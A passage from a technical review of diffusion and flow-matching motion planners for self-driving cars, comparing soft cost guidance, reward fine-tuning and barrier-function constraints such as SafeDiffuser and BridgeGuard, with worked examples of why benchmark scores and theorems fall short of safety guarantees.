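On ordinary roads, rule-based planners have performed better than this argument suggests. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports a score of 90.0 on Val14 for a textbook planner that compares candidate paths using hand-written costs. Diffusion Planner scored 89.9. On Test14-hard, a set of difficult scenes, the textbook planner scored 79.3 with reactive traffic, while *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) reports 68.9 for Diffusion Planner. Zheng and colleagues got their own best results by adding a rule-based refinement stage, which raised Diffusion Planner's scores to 94.3 on Val14 and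 82.0 on Test14-hard.

### Guidance as a soft penalty

Each sample from Diffusion Planner combines an eight-second plan for the car with predictions for the ten nearest vehicles, so a plan to merge can come with a prediction that the car behind will make room. The training loss has no term for collisions, but guidance lets a designer add one without retraining the model.

The designer writes a cost $\mathcal{E}(x)$, which is higher for worse plans. If $q(x)$ is the learned distribution, the aim is to sample from

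$$p(x) \;\propto\; q(x)\, e^{-\mathcal{E}(x)}$$

To approximate this, Zheng and colleagues change the score at each denoising step:

$$\tilde{s} = s_\theta\big(x^{(t)}\big) - \nabla_{x^{(t)}}\, \mathcal{E}\big(\mu_\theta(x^{(t)})\big)$$

The first term pulls the sample towards human driving, and the second pushes it towards lower cost. The sample is still noisy, so the planner computes the cost from $\mu_\theta$, the network's current estimate of the clean trajectory.

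The team wrote functions that penalize coming too close to other vehicles, leaving the drivable area, missing a target speed and exceeding comfort limits. In one scene, collision guidance alone sent the car off the road to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind. When they added the penalty for leaving the drivable area, the car avoided the vehicle and stayed on the road. Their evidence for guidance is individual scenes like this one, not a benchmark score.

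A small example shows why such a cost cannot guarantee safety. Suppose the car is behind the parked van again and can only pull out, which would hit the oncoming car, or wait. The policy has learned to pull out 90 per cent of the time, so the odds of pulling out are 9 to 1. A collision cost of 5 multiplies those odds by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067, which leaves a 5.7 per cent chance of a crash. A designer who wants the car to make progress might also put a cost on waiting, which would raise that chance.

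| Learned chance of pulling out | Collision cost | Cost of waiting | Chance of pulling out after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0 | 5.7% |
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 55% |
| 99% | 5 | 0 | 40% |
| 99% | 5 | 3 | 93% |
| 90% | 20 | 3 | 0.00004% |

Only the difference between the two costs matters, so a preference for progress cancels part of the collision cost. A strong learned habit has the same effect. A collision cost of 20 makes the crash extremely rare but not impossible, and even that requires exact sampling. Zheng and colleagues recommend smooth costs whose gradients stay at a similar size across situations, which is hard to reconcile with an enormous collision cost.

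The collision cost also depends on where the planner expects other vehicles to be. As written, the guidance equation adjusts the whole sample, including those predictions. Unless the programmer holds the predictions fixed, guidance can therefore lower the cost by moving another vehicle's predicted position out of the way.

Steering is also possible without a hand-written cost. Tan and colleagues trained a flow-matching network both with and without information about neighbouring vehicles. When generating a plan, they exaggerate the difference between the two predicted velocities:

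$$\tilde{v} = (1-\omega)\, v_{\text{without}} + \omega\, v_{\text{with}}, \qquad \omega > 1$$

This strengthens the influence of other traffic on the plan, but nothing in the formula refers to collisions.

### Starting from typical trajectories

DiffusionDrive starts denoising from 20 typical trajectories, or anchors, instead of pure noise. The network also scores each finished candidate, and the planner selects the one with the highest score. Liao and colleagues built the system in stages from Transfuser, a planner that outputs a single trajectory and scored 84.0 on NAVSIM. Standard diffusion raised the score to 84.6, and the anchors and shortened denoising raised it to 85.7. A redesigned denoising network brought it to 88.1, compared with 86.5 for the best earlier planner in their table.

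The anchors raised variety from 11 to 70 per cent on the team's own measure, which is based on how little the candidates overlap, but raised the NAVSIM score by only 1.1 points. Most of the overall improvement in the score came from the redesigned network.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeDrive*, point out an inconsistency in DiffusionDrive's training. It adds noise to an anchor but asks the network to recover the recorded trajectory, so the denoising does not reverse the noising. Their alternative, a diffusion bridge, connects the two trajectories directly:

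$$x_t = a_t\, y + b_t\, x + c_t\, \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the recorded trajectory, $y$ is the nearest anchor and $\varepsilon$ is noise. At one end of the bridge, $a_t = 1$ and the other two coefficients are zero, which leaves the anchor. At the other end, $b_t = 1$ and the others are zero, which leaves the recorded trajectory. The network learns to turn the anchor into the recorded trajectory. During driving, a classifier picks one anchor and the network refines it into a plan. No random noise is added at this stage, so the choice of manoeuvre depends mainly on the classifier. The team shows an example in which a badly wrong anchor leads to a failed plan.

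On Bench2Drive, BridgeDrive succeeded on 75.0 per cent of routes, against 67.3 per cent for the best earlier systems, SimLingo and TransFuser++. With the same perception network and training data as BridgeDrive, DiffusionDrive reached 58.2 per cent and ordinary diffusion without anchors reached 67.3 per cent. The form of BridgeDrive's output mattered almost as much as its diffusion bridge, since its success rate fell to 59.9 per cent when it produced positions at fixed times instead of a path and a separate speed.

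The team then adapted BridgeDrive to LEAD, a dataset with a refined expert driver. The change of dataset and the accompanying adjustments raised its success rate by 14 points to 89.3 per cent, compared with 86.8 for LEAD's own planner. This is some of the best evidence that a better-taught policy drives better.

NAVSIM showed almost none of these differences. BridgeDrive scored 88.0 there and DiffusionDrive 88.1, although the two were 17 points apart in closed-loop driving.

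BridgeDrive also had a low comfort score on Bench2Drive, which its developers took as a sign that it prioritizes safety. That reading looks doubtful because *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the comfort metric mostly measures how long a car stands still. Across eight models, comfort scores had a 0.97 correlation with stationary time.

### Constraint terms in flow matching

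Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *GuideFlow*, try to build what they call hard constraints into flow matching. They intervene in three ways:

- **Correcting the velocity.** They choose a trajectory that obeys the rules, compute the velocity $v^c$ that would lead straight to it, and use it to adjust the network's velocity $v$.
- **Replacing the sample.** Partway through generation, they swap the half-formed trajectory for one that obeys the rules, and the remaining steps adapt it to the scene.
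- **Training with an energy.** They train the model to assign higher energy to plans that break the rules, and the last part of generation moves towards lower energy.

None of these is a hard constraint in the sense of a guarantee. After the first two, the network goes on changing the trajectory, and the third is another penalty. The velocity correction is also odd as printed:

$$v^* = v - 2\lambda\, \frac{v \cdot v^c}{\lVert v^c \rVert^2}\, v^c$$

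With the team's setting of $\lambda = 0.1$, this removes a fifth of the velocity's component along $v^c$ and so turns the velocity away from the rule-abiding direction. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ would remove that component entirely. In tests, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the score from 24.5 to 13.5, which the team attributes to too much interference with the flow.

On Navhard, a difficult two-stage version of NAVSIM, GuideFlow's best combination, which leaves out the velocity correction, scored 27.1, compared with 23.1 for its baseline. Its drivable-area scores were 80.5 and 76.7 in the two stages, so roughly a fifth of the plans still left the drivable area. Adding a separately trained network to choose among many candidates raised the total to 43.0, just ahead of the 42.1 of DriveSuprim, which also selects from scored candidates. Selection therefore raised the score far more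 than the constraints did. On Bench2Drive, the success rate rose from 50.0 to 51.4 per cent, or three more routes out of 220.

GuideFlow also lets the user ask for more assertive driving. When Liu and colleagues set this control to its maximum, the progress score rose from 79.6 to 82.3, but the total score fell from 27.1 to 26.3.

*Beyond Imitation* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents CATG, a planner from an overlapping team. CATG uses similar ideas and concentrates on keeping the car on the road. It replaces the initial noise with a rule-abiding trajectory instead of intervening partway through generation. It generates 100 candidates with 100 steps each, and a separate network picks the final plan. CATG came second in the NAVSIM v2 challenge with a score of 51.3. Its drivable-area score was a perfect 100 in the first stage but 95.4 in the second, where its collision score was 88.9. The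 team did not test CATG's three constraints separately, so their individual contributions are unknown. The paper on BridgeGuard, which also places constraints inside the generator, has since reported gains over planners of this kind.

### Rewarding good outcomes

Imitation training penalises distance from the recorded trajectory, but an error of 30 centimetres may be harmless on an open road and serious beside a lorry. Many teams therefore follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the outcomes of its own choices. *SilentWAM* (2026) describes one version, in which the trained planner proposes a trajectory and the training program stretches or shrinks it to make several candidates. A simulator scores how well each candidate avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress. The program then updates the planner to favour the better candidates, with an extra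 term that keeps the planner close to the recorded driving.

The reward is often the benchmark score itself, as in SilentWAM and *ReflectDrive-2* (2026). *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on NAVSIM's training scenes raised a planner's score from 88.3 to 89.7. Training on the test scenes raised it to 94.8, but that figure measures how closely the planner can fit known scenes, not how well it would drive in new ones.

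*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) gives the formula for the NAVSIM score:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

All the terms lie between 0 and 1. NC stands for no at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Causing a collision with another vehicle sets NC to zero, so no amount of progress can rescue that plan. Training, however, maximises the average reward over many plans. Suppose a brisk manoeuvre scores 1 whenever it succeeds, while a cautious one makes 70 per cent of the progress and scores

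$$\frac{5 \times 0.7 + 5 + 2}{12} = 0.875$$

The brisk manoeuvre has a higher average reward as long as it crashes less than 12.5 per cent of the time. Adding a penalty of 100 per crash would lower this threshold to about 0.12 per cent, but no finite penalty would lower it to zero.

A similar conflict appears in real results. On Val14 with reactive traffic, the rule-aligned planner in *Learning to Explain While Planning* had a better collision score than Diffusion Planner (94.0 versus 93.0), but a lower progress score (94.9 versus 96.6) and a lower total (81.4 versus 82.7). An engineer who chose by total score would have kept Diffusion Planner, which did worse on collisions. The conflict did not appear on Test14-hard, where the rule-aligned planner had both a better collision score (92.1 versus 87.0) and a higher total.

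*RAPiD* first trains a critic, a network that estimates how good a plan is. It then trains a faster version of Diffusion Planner, using the critic's ratings as a reward with a small weight so that they do not overpower the learned driving behaviour. On the road, the planner generates several plans and the critic picks one. The whole process takes 18 milliseconds instead of 101, which lets the car react sooner, but the critic's ratings are still learned estimates.

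Tan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning needs careful reward design and a safe way to explore, and that its use in driving has mostly been limited to simulation or simple real-world settings.

### What the scores say about road safety

Benchmark scores have risen quickly. On the original NAVSIM test, *ExecDiffuser* reached 92.6, more than four points above DiffusionDrive. On the newer version, *OSWAM* (2026) scored 90.3, the same as the human drivers in the recordings. But a planner can match the humans' total and still be less safe, because the humans scored 100 for both avoiding at-fault collisions and staying on the drivable area, and lost points for progress and comfort.

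*ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports a driving score of 97.7 on Bench2Drive. The score combines route completion with penalties for violations. ROSE-Drive is a runtime system added to an existing driving model, so the result is not due to the policy alone. On Fail2Drive, a test of unusual situations, it raised BridgeDrive's success rate from 85.0 to 96.5 per cent.

A method's score on one benchmark is also a poor predictor of its score on another. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) retrained Diffusion Planner for Bench2Drive and gave it perfect information about the surrounding vehicles and roads. The planner completed only 26.4 per cent of the routes successfully. Many lanes in the simulator's map data are very long, and cropping them to the area around the car raised the driving score from 37.8 to 58.8.

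BridgeDrive's success rates of 75 and 89 per cent correspond to about 165 and 196 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes. Each route is around 150 metres long and contains a staged hazard, such as a car cutting in. Success means finishing within the time limit without any traffic violation (*BLUE*, 2026), so a failure may be a crash, a missed red light or a car that waits too long.

For this reason, the 11 per cent of routes that BridgeDrive failed is not a crash rate. It also can't be converted into a rate per kilometre, because the routes total only about 33 kilometres and contain many hazards that might be rare in ordinary driving. The higher figure does show that the second version handles these simulated hazards better than the first, but it still fails about one in nine of them.

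Even a perfect score on all 220 routes would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the routes were a random sample of hazards, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.4 per cent per hazard, at 95 per cent confidence. Each of the 44 types of hazard has only five routes, so a perfect score on one type would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent for that type. Crash rates per kilometre have to come from records of vehicles on real roads.

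## The view that constraints belong inside the generator

Training, guidance and rewards can make a dangerous plan rare but not impossible. Other researchers change the sampling procedure so that, in theory, it cannot finish on a plan that breaks a stated rule. They leave the trained network unchanged and impose the rule as a hard condition during denoising, solving a small optimisation problem to keep each step as close as possible to the one the network proposed.

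Constraints inside the generator can be written after training, so designers can handle a closed lane by adding an inequality instead of collecting new driving data. The network also keeps running after each correction, so it can adjust the rest of the plan to fit. If an engineer instead clipped a finished plan to the edge of an obstacle, the clipped part might meet the rest at a sharp corner. Xiao and colleagues enforce their rules at every denoising step for this reason. Clipping is also hard to define for some rules, such as a limit on a combination of position and speed, where it isn't obvious which of the two to change.

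Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots, because the method started there in 2023 with SafeDiffuser.

### Denoising as controlled motion

SafeDiffuser uses the same barrier condition as the cruise-control example, but time means something different. In cruise control, the state was the car's speed and gap, and it changed as the car drove. In SafeDiffuser, the state is the position of a waypoint in an unfinished plan, and it changes as denoising proceeds. Each waypoint $x_k$ starts somewhere random and drifts towards its final place. Xiao and colleagues treat this drift as a velocity that a controller can choose:

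$$\dot{x}_k = u_k$$

The network's ordinary denoising step, divided by the step length, gives a proposed velocity $u_k^{\text{net}}$. The designer supplies a function $b(x)$ that is positive where a waypoint may be and negative where it may not. SafeDiffuser then solves a quadratic program with one condition per waypoint:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \sum_k \lVert u_k - u_k^{\text{net}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b(x_k)\cdot u_k + \alpha\big(b(x_k)\big) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } k$$

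It moves the waypoints at the corrected velocities, returns the result to the network, and repeats this at every denoising step.

This is easier than controlling a car, because a waypoint can move in any direction at any speed. For the same reason, the method does not show that a car could follow the finished plan.

Take an obstacle that is a disc of radius 2 centred at the origin, with a waypoint at $(1, 0)$, inside it. A suitable barrier is $b = x^2 + y^2 - 4$, which equals $-3$ at the waypoint. Its gradient there is $(2, 0)$. With a linear rate of 1, the condition reads

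$$2\,u_x - 3 \ge 0, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad u_x \ge 1.5$$

The waypoint must move outward at a speed of at least 1.5. If the network outputs the velocity $(0.5, 1)$, the quadratic program returns $(1.5, 1)$, raising the outward part to the minimum and leaving the sideways part unchanged. After a step of length 0.1, the waypoint is at $(1.15, 0.1)$, where $b$ is about $-2.67$.

### Leaving the obstacle before denoising ends

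An ordinary barrier keeps a system in the safe set if the system starts there. Denoising starts from random noise, so some waypoints usually start inside an obstacle, and the correction has to move them out before the last denoising step.

A linear rate does not quite manage this. If the waypoint in the example moves only as fast as the condition requires, then $\dot{b} = -b$ and $b(t) = -3e^{-t}$, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Now replace the linear rate with a square root, so that the violation $V = -b$ shrinks at the rate $\dot{V} = -\sqrt{V}$. The solution is

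$$\sqrt{V(t)} = \sqrt{3} - \frac{t}{2}$$

and the waypoint reaches the boundary at $t = 2\sqrt{3}$, or about 3.5 time units.

| Time | Violation with linear rate | Violation with square-root rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 3.46 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0 |

The linear rate is faster at first, but it weakens in proportion to the violation. The square-root rate weakens more slowly, so it can reduce the violation to zero in finite time, a property called finite-time convergence.

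SafeDiffuser has a linear rate, and its 2023 preprint relied on randomness to get waypoints across the boundary. Xiao and colleagues argued that a waypoint near the boundary has some chance $p$ of jumping across at each noisy step, so its chance of having crossed after $j$ steps is $1-(1-p)^j$. The phrase "almost probability 1" in that version's theorem comes from this argument. If $p$ is 10 per cent, a waypoint with 50 steps left still has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending up in the obstacle.

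The version published in 2025 removes the need for luck by aiming past the boundary. It replaces $b$ in the condition with $b - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a small positive margin. Xiao and colleagues prove that every waypoint is outside the obstacle by the end, provided that the condition holds throughout denoising and

$$\gamma \;\ge\; \big|\gamma - b(x_k^{\text{start}})\big|\, e^{-\varepsilon N}$$

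Here $\varepsilon$ is the linear rate and $N$ is the length of the denoising process. A shorter process needs a larger margin, which enlarges the forbidden area. For the waypoint in the example, a process of length 5 needs a margin of about 0.02, which is like enlarging the disc's radius from 2 to 2.005. A process of length 2 needs a margin of 0.47, which is like enlarging the radius to 2.11.

### Softer conditions at the start

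Strict enforcement from the first step can also trap a waypoint on the wrong side of an obstacle. Once the waypoint has left the obstacle on one side, the condition prevents it from crossing back, even if the network is pulling it towards a better place on the other side. SafeDiffuser therefore comes in three variants. The robust one applies the full condition throughout, and the other two start with a weaker one.

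The relaxed variant adds a slack variable to each waypoint's condition, so a waypoint can violate the condition but incurs a penalty. The weight on the slack falls to zero before denoising ends, after which every waypoint must satisfy its condition.

The time-varying variant replaces the rule $b \ge 0$ with $b \ge \sigma(t)$. The designer chooses a $\sigma$ that starts low enough for the initial noise to satisfy the rule and rises to zero by the end of generation. For the waypoint at $(1, 0)$, $\sigma$ can start at $-3$, which is equivalent to starting with a disc of radius 1 and growing it to radius 2.

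In the preprint, Xiao and colleagues tested the variants on a maze with two added obstacles. An unconstrained diffusion planner had a worst barrier value of $-0.98$, where $-1$ is the centre of an obstacle. With SafeDiffuser, the worst value was within a millionth of zero, and the team attributes the remaining difference to rounding or the finite step size. The average task score fell from 1.02 to between 0.76 and 0.81, but the size of the loss is uncertain because scores varied so much between runs. SafeDiffuser was clearly slower, taking 0.106 seconds per denoising step instead of 0.007. All 256 steps took about 27 seconds, which is far too long for a moving car.

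The team also made two simulated walking robots keep their heads below a roof. Their scores fell slightly, from 0.35 to 0.31 and from 0.46 to 0.43. A robot arm's score rose from 0.65 to 0.93 when it had to stay within its joint limits, perhaps because the limits also prevented collisions. A rule can therefore improve a policy's performance if the policy was failing because it broke that rule.

### Local traps

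SafeDiffuser's conditions apply to each waypoint separately and don't keep neighbouring waypoints close together. Suppose the network is drawing a path straight through the disc from the example, with consecutive waypoints at $(0.1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 0)$. The barrier is $-3.99$ at both, but the gradients point in opposite directions, so the condition pushes the first waypoint right and the second left, each at a speed of almost 20. They can end up on opposite sides of the disc, about 4 units apart instead of 0.2.

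Both waypoints now satisfy the rule, but a car driving from one to the other would go through the obstacle. At the obstacle's exact centre, the gradient is zero and no velocity satisfies the condition.

Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap, where a waypoint is stuck on an obstacle's boundary with a large jump between it and its neighbour. They designed the two softer variants partly to avoid these traps. In *SafeFlowMatcher*, Yang, Jang and Han (2025) broadened the definition to any large jump between neighbouring waypoints, because they found broken paths whose waypoints were not on a boundary. They trace the problem to the starting noise, which places neighbouring waypoints at unrelated positions. Early corrections then push them in unrelated directions, and the network can't always pull them back together.

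Traps get more complicated when several robots plan at once. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) adds a barrier for each pair of robots and further conditions against deadlock, in which robots block one another. The paper reports fewer violations than with unconstrained planners.

### SafeFlow and a correction that grows stronger

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Flow Matching*, moved the idea to flow matching. Their method, SafeFlow, adds a correction to the learned velocity and makes it as small as the barrier condition allows. It gets waypoints out on time with a linear rate whose strength grows without limit as generation ends. One rate that qualifies is $1/(1-t)$, where generation runs from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. The violation then obeys

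$$\dot{V} = -\frac{V}{1-t}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V(t) = V(0)\,(1-t)$$

A violation of 3 falls to 1.5 halfway through, to 0.3 at $t = 0.9$, and to zero at the end. The rate grows to infinity, but the violation shrinks in proportion, so the required speed stays moderate.

As printed, SafeFlow's definition of a valid barrier requires the finished plan to be safe, which would make the main theorem true by assumption. The theorem doesn't need this requirement, because the growing rate forces the violation to zero as long as the barrier condition can be met.

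In 1,000 simulated navigation trials, SafeFlow avoided every obstacle, while ordinary flow matching did so in 11 per cent. In 1,000 trials with a simulated seven-joint arm, SafeFlow succeeded in 100 per cent and ordinary flow matching in 14 per cent. The obstacles in the arm task were absent from the training data, which supports the claim that designers can add rules after training. Planning a navigation path took 0.38 seconds with SafeFlow and 0.26 seconds with ordinary flow matching. Zero failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but the result is good evidence that the correction works as predicted.

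Dai and colleagues also found that SafeDiffuser's three variants avoided the obstacles in only 5 to 16 per cent of navigation trials. They blame its random sampling and a barrier theory that assumes a safe start. In Yang and colleagues' maze tests, however, SafeDiffuser nearly always kept its waypoints out of the obstacles, but often produced broken paths. The tasks and settings differed, and the margin $\gamma$ may explain part of the gap, since waypoints can stop just inside an obstacle when the rate is linear and there is no margin.

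### Predict first, then correct

SafeFlowMatcher addresses local traps by starting the correction later. It first runs flow matching without any constraint, often in a single step, to get a rough but connected path, and only then applies the barrier. Neighbouring waypoints are close together by then, so they usually need similar corrections.

During the correction phase, the network continues to refine the path. Near the end of ordinary flow matching, the learned velocity is roughly the distance to the network's best guess divided by the remaining time, $1-t$. Small errors in the guess can therefore cause large movements. Yang and colleagues multiply the velocity by $\alpha(1-t)$, which cancels the division and leaves a steady pull towards the guess. They then find the smallest change to each waypoint's velocity that satisfies

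$$\nabla b(x_k)\cdot u_k + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(b(x_k)-\delta\big)\,\big|b(x_k)-\delta\big|^{\rho} \ge 0$$

Here $\delta$ is a safety margin, $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the correction, and the exponent $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. Setting $\rho = 0.5$ gives the square-root rate from the earlier example. A slack variable can be added to soften the condition at first, as in the relaxed variant of SafeDiffuser. The theorem states that every waypoint reaches the region where $b \ge \delta$ in finite time and stays there.

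The team compared the methods over 100 trials in a maze with two obstacles. The score reflects how soon the robot reaches its goal.

| Planner | Lowest barrier value | Paths with a trap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching, no constraint | −1.000 | 0% | 1.42 |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 0.010 | 100% | 1.44 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 0.010 | 72% | 1.44 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | −0.003 | 69% | 1.51 |
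| Flow matching, relaxed constraint from the first step | 0.010 | 12% | 1.40 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0.010 | 0% | 1.63 |

The fifth row uses the same trained network as SafeFlowMatcher, so the comparison suggests starting later helps. Starting later also saves time. With eight correction steps, SafeFlowMatcher planned a path in 0.042 seconds without any traps, while the relaxed SafeDiffuser took 1.2 seconds. With only four steps, 17 per cent of the paths had small jumps near an obstacle, though they still reached the goal.

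A single prediction step is not always enough. In a block-stacking example, one prediction step followed by 999 correction steps produced a failed path, while 600 prediction steps followed by 400 correction steps produced a successful one. Correction can also do little about a badly chosen manoeuvre. Zhang, Li and da Silva (2026), in *Latent Barrier Steering*, note that repairing waypoints becomes difficult when an obstacle blocks the whole chosen route, and propose steering towards another manoeuvre before correction begins.

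### Continuous proofs and discrete steps

The theorems behind SafeDiffuser, SafeFlow and SafeFlowMatcher describe waypoints that move continuously, but a computer moves them in discrete steps. A velocity that satisfies the barrier condition at the start of a step may no longer satisfy it partway through.

For the disc obstacle, the error is on the safe side, because a waypoint on the edge that moves along the tangent ends up slightly outside the disc. The error is unsafe when the waypoint must stay inside a circle, such as a circular road edge with a radius of 20 metres. The barrier is then $b = 400 - x^2 - y^2$, and a waypoint at $(20, 0)$ with velocity $(0, 10)$ satisfies the condition exactly. After a jump of length 0.1 it is at $(20, 1)$, about 2.5 centimetres beyond the edge. A jump of length 0.01 would leave it a quarter of a millimetre out. Later corrections push the waypoint back,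 but an error made in the final step is never corrected.

Finite-time rates add their own error. Under the square-root rule, $b$ may fall at a rate of 0.05 at a waypoint where $b = 0.0025$. Over a jump of length 0.1, $b$ can then fall by 0.005, to $-0.0025$. A small margin such as SafeFlowMatcher's $\delta$ can absorb errors of this size, but only if the designer has worked out how large they can be.

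The time limit in the SafeFlowMatcher theorem is harder to reconcile with the experiments. The theorem bounds the time a waypoint needs, once the condition is hard, by

$$\frac{(\delta - b)^{1-\rho}}{\varepsilon\,(1-\rho)}$$

In the maze, Yang and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.9$. With these values, a waypoint that falls short of the margin by 1 could need 20 time units to correct, and one that falls short by 0.01 could need 12.6, but the correction phase lasts only one unit. The tested paths were safe anyway, so something other than this bound must explain their safety, perhaps a different scaling of time in the code. When the team tried 30 combinations of $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$, two produced paths that entered an obstacle. Both had the weakest correction strength and one of the two highest exponents, where the theory predicts slow convergence.

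The barrier condition can be written for discrete steps from the start. A discrete control barrier function limits how far the barrier value can fall from one step to the next, rather than its rate of change. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang et al., 2025) uses such conditions in a planner that executes only the first action of each plan and then replans.

None of this covers the space between waypoints. If a car travels at 15 metres per second and has a waypoint every half-second, its waypoints are 7.5 metres apart. A parked car 4.5 metres long fits in that gap, so the path could run through the parked car even if every waypoint is safe. Xiao and colleagues leave safety between waypoints to a lower-level controller with its own barriers.

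### BridgeGuard brings the idea to driving

The maze obstacles were fixed shapes with known formulas. On the road, a planner must infer from its sensors where other vehicles are and where they will be when the car gets there. *BridgeGuard* (October 2026), from Bosch Research and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, replaces the known formulas with a learned one and adds it to existing driving planners without retraining them.

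During training, the team knows each obstacle's size and motion. In coordinates centred on the obstacle, with half-length $a$ and half-width $c$, they define

$$\Gamma = \left(\frac{x}{a}\right)^8 + \left(\frac{y}{c}\right)^8 - 1, \qquad \ell = \max\big(0,\ \arctan(-\Gamma)\big)$$

The eighth powers describe a rectangle with rounded corners. The value $\ell$, which the team calls a distance function, is zero outside the rectangle and positive inside. A network called DistanceFieldNet learns to predict $\ell$, and the direction in which it decreases, for any position and any moment in the next half-second. Its input is the planner's own top-down representation of the scene.

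The training data come from a rule-based expert driver in simulation. The expert rarely hits other vehicles, so its recorded paths contain almost no positive values. The team therefore trained the network at points along typical trajectories like those BridgeDrive starts from, some of which pass through other cars. With ten training points per scene, this gave a success rate of 72.7 per cent on Bench2Drive, against 70.2 per cent with points from the expert's path. This difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

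In its ideal form, the correction changes the score during denoising:

$$\tilde{s} = s - \gamma(t)\,\nabla \ell$$

This looks like soft guidance, except that the weight $\gamma(t)$ grows without limit as denoising ends. In effect, the collision cost becomes infinite.

The running system does not move the waypoints one by one. At each denoising step, it takes the network's estimate of the finished path and fits a curve to it:

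$$y = \eta_1 x + \eta_2 x^2 + \eta_4 x^4$$

Here $x$ is the distance ahead of the car and $y$ is the distance to the side. BridgeGuard adjusts the three coefficients to lower the predicted value of $\ell$, then takes new waypoints from the adjusted curve. Because all the waypoints lie on one smooth curve, two close neighbours can't jump to opposite sides of an obstacle. But the curve must not be too simple. Without the fourth-power term, adding BridgeGuard to BridgeDrive gave a success rate of 73.2 per cent, below the 75.0 per cent of BridgeDrive alone.

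The full version raised BridgeDrive's driving score on Bench2Drive from 88.0 to 90.9 and its success rate from 75.0 to 76.4 per cent, which is about three more successful routes out of 220. It also raised the driving score of a version of DiffusionDrive that outputs a path and a separate speed from 80.8 to 90.5, and its success rate from 58.2 to 74.1 per cent, or 35 more routes. In one left turn where BridgeDrive hit an oncoming vehicle, BridgeGuard went around it.

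BridgeGuard's gain in success rate over BridgeDrive may be smaller than the headline figure. In a comparison of training points, the same setting of 20 points from two typical trajectories averaged a 75.2 per cent success rate, with a spread of about one percentage point. That is nearly the same as BridgeDrive alone, although the driving score was still about three points higher. The correction helps most when the underlying planner is weak. When both systems used the better LEAD training data, BridgeGuard succeeded on 89.8 per cent of routes and BridgeDrive on 89.3 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs.

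### Where BridgeGuard departs from its theorem

*BridgeGuard* proves that the finished plan is safe with probability one for an idealised process that runs in continuous time, moves every waypoint freely and uses the true distance function. The team states that the guarantee does not directly extend to the system they tested.

Even the ideal process needs a distance function with a strong enough slope. On average over the plans being generated, $\ell$ must be no larger than the square of its gradient, so that plans inside an obstacle are pushed out. The eighth powers make $\ell$ very flat near an obstacle's centre. If the obstacle has a half-width of 1 metre, then at a waypoint halfway from its centre to its side, $\ell$ is 0.78 and the squared gradient is 0.001. At 95 per cent of the way, the figures are 0.32 and 25. The condition can therefore hold if few plans go deep into an obstacle,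 but the team did not verify that it does. They list the weak slope as a limitation.

The theorem also assumes that the slope of $\ell$ changes gradually, with bounded curvature. But in this example the slope jumps from 8 per metre to zero at the obstacle's edge, so the proof would need an extra argument to cover the function BridgeGuard was designed around.

In the car, DistanceFieldNet's prediction replaces the true distance function. If the network misses a cyclist, no correction, however strong, will move the path away from them. The network's output formula also can approach zero but never reach it. Since the theorem defines a plan as safe exactly when the distance function is zero, no plan would count as safe under the learned function.

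The three-coefficient curve also breaks the assumption that the ideal process can move each waypoint in any direction, including backwards along the road, which would amount to slowing down. BridgeGuard can only bend the path, and it keeps the planner's target speed fixed. If a stopped lorry fills the road, BridgeGuard has to rely on the original planner to brake. If the only safe path has a shape that the formula can't produce, the correction won't find it.

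The strength of the correction is finite as well. The theorem requires it to grow at least as fast as a constant divided by $t$, where $t$ is the remaining denoising time. BridgeGuard uses $1/(t+\epsilon)$, which never exceeds $1/\epsilon$. In a simple case where the violation shrinks at a relative rate equal to this strength, denoising from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$ multiplies the violation by $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, so about 1 per cent of it would remain with $\epsilon = 0.01$. Removing $\epsilon$ would not solve the problem in practice, because a very large correction applied over a finite step could push the path far past its target.

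The theorem describes a random process in continuous time, whereas the version built on BridgeDrive takes a limited number of deterministic steps. A correction computed at the start of a step points downhill, but a long enough step can pass the low point and go up the other side. The proof contains no limit on step size that would prevent this.

Closing all these gaps would still leave BridgeGuard with a narrow definition of safety. It treats the car as a point and adds no margin around obstacles. It would therefore count a plan as safe if the centre of a 1.8-metre-wide car passed 0.5 metres from the side of a lorry, even though the car would overlap the lorry by 0.4 metres. The rule also covers only the next half second. At 15 metres per second, that is 7.5 metres of road, while the car in the braking example needed 18.75 metres to stop. A plan can therefore satisfy the rule at every checked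 waypoint and still leave the car unable to avoid a crash.

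## The view that every plan should be checked from outside

BridgeGuard checks a plan over the next half-second. A checker outside the policy can be stricter and let the car follow a plan only if the car will still be able to stop or swerve safely afterwards. The checker doesn't need to know how the policy works, so engineers can prove the checker correct without proving anything about the policy.

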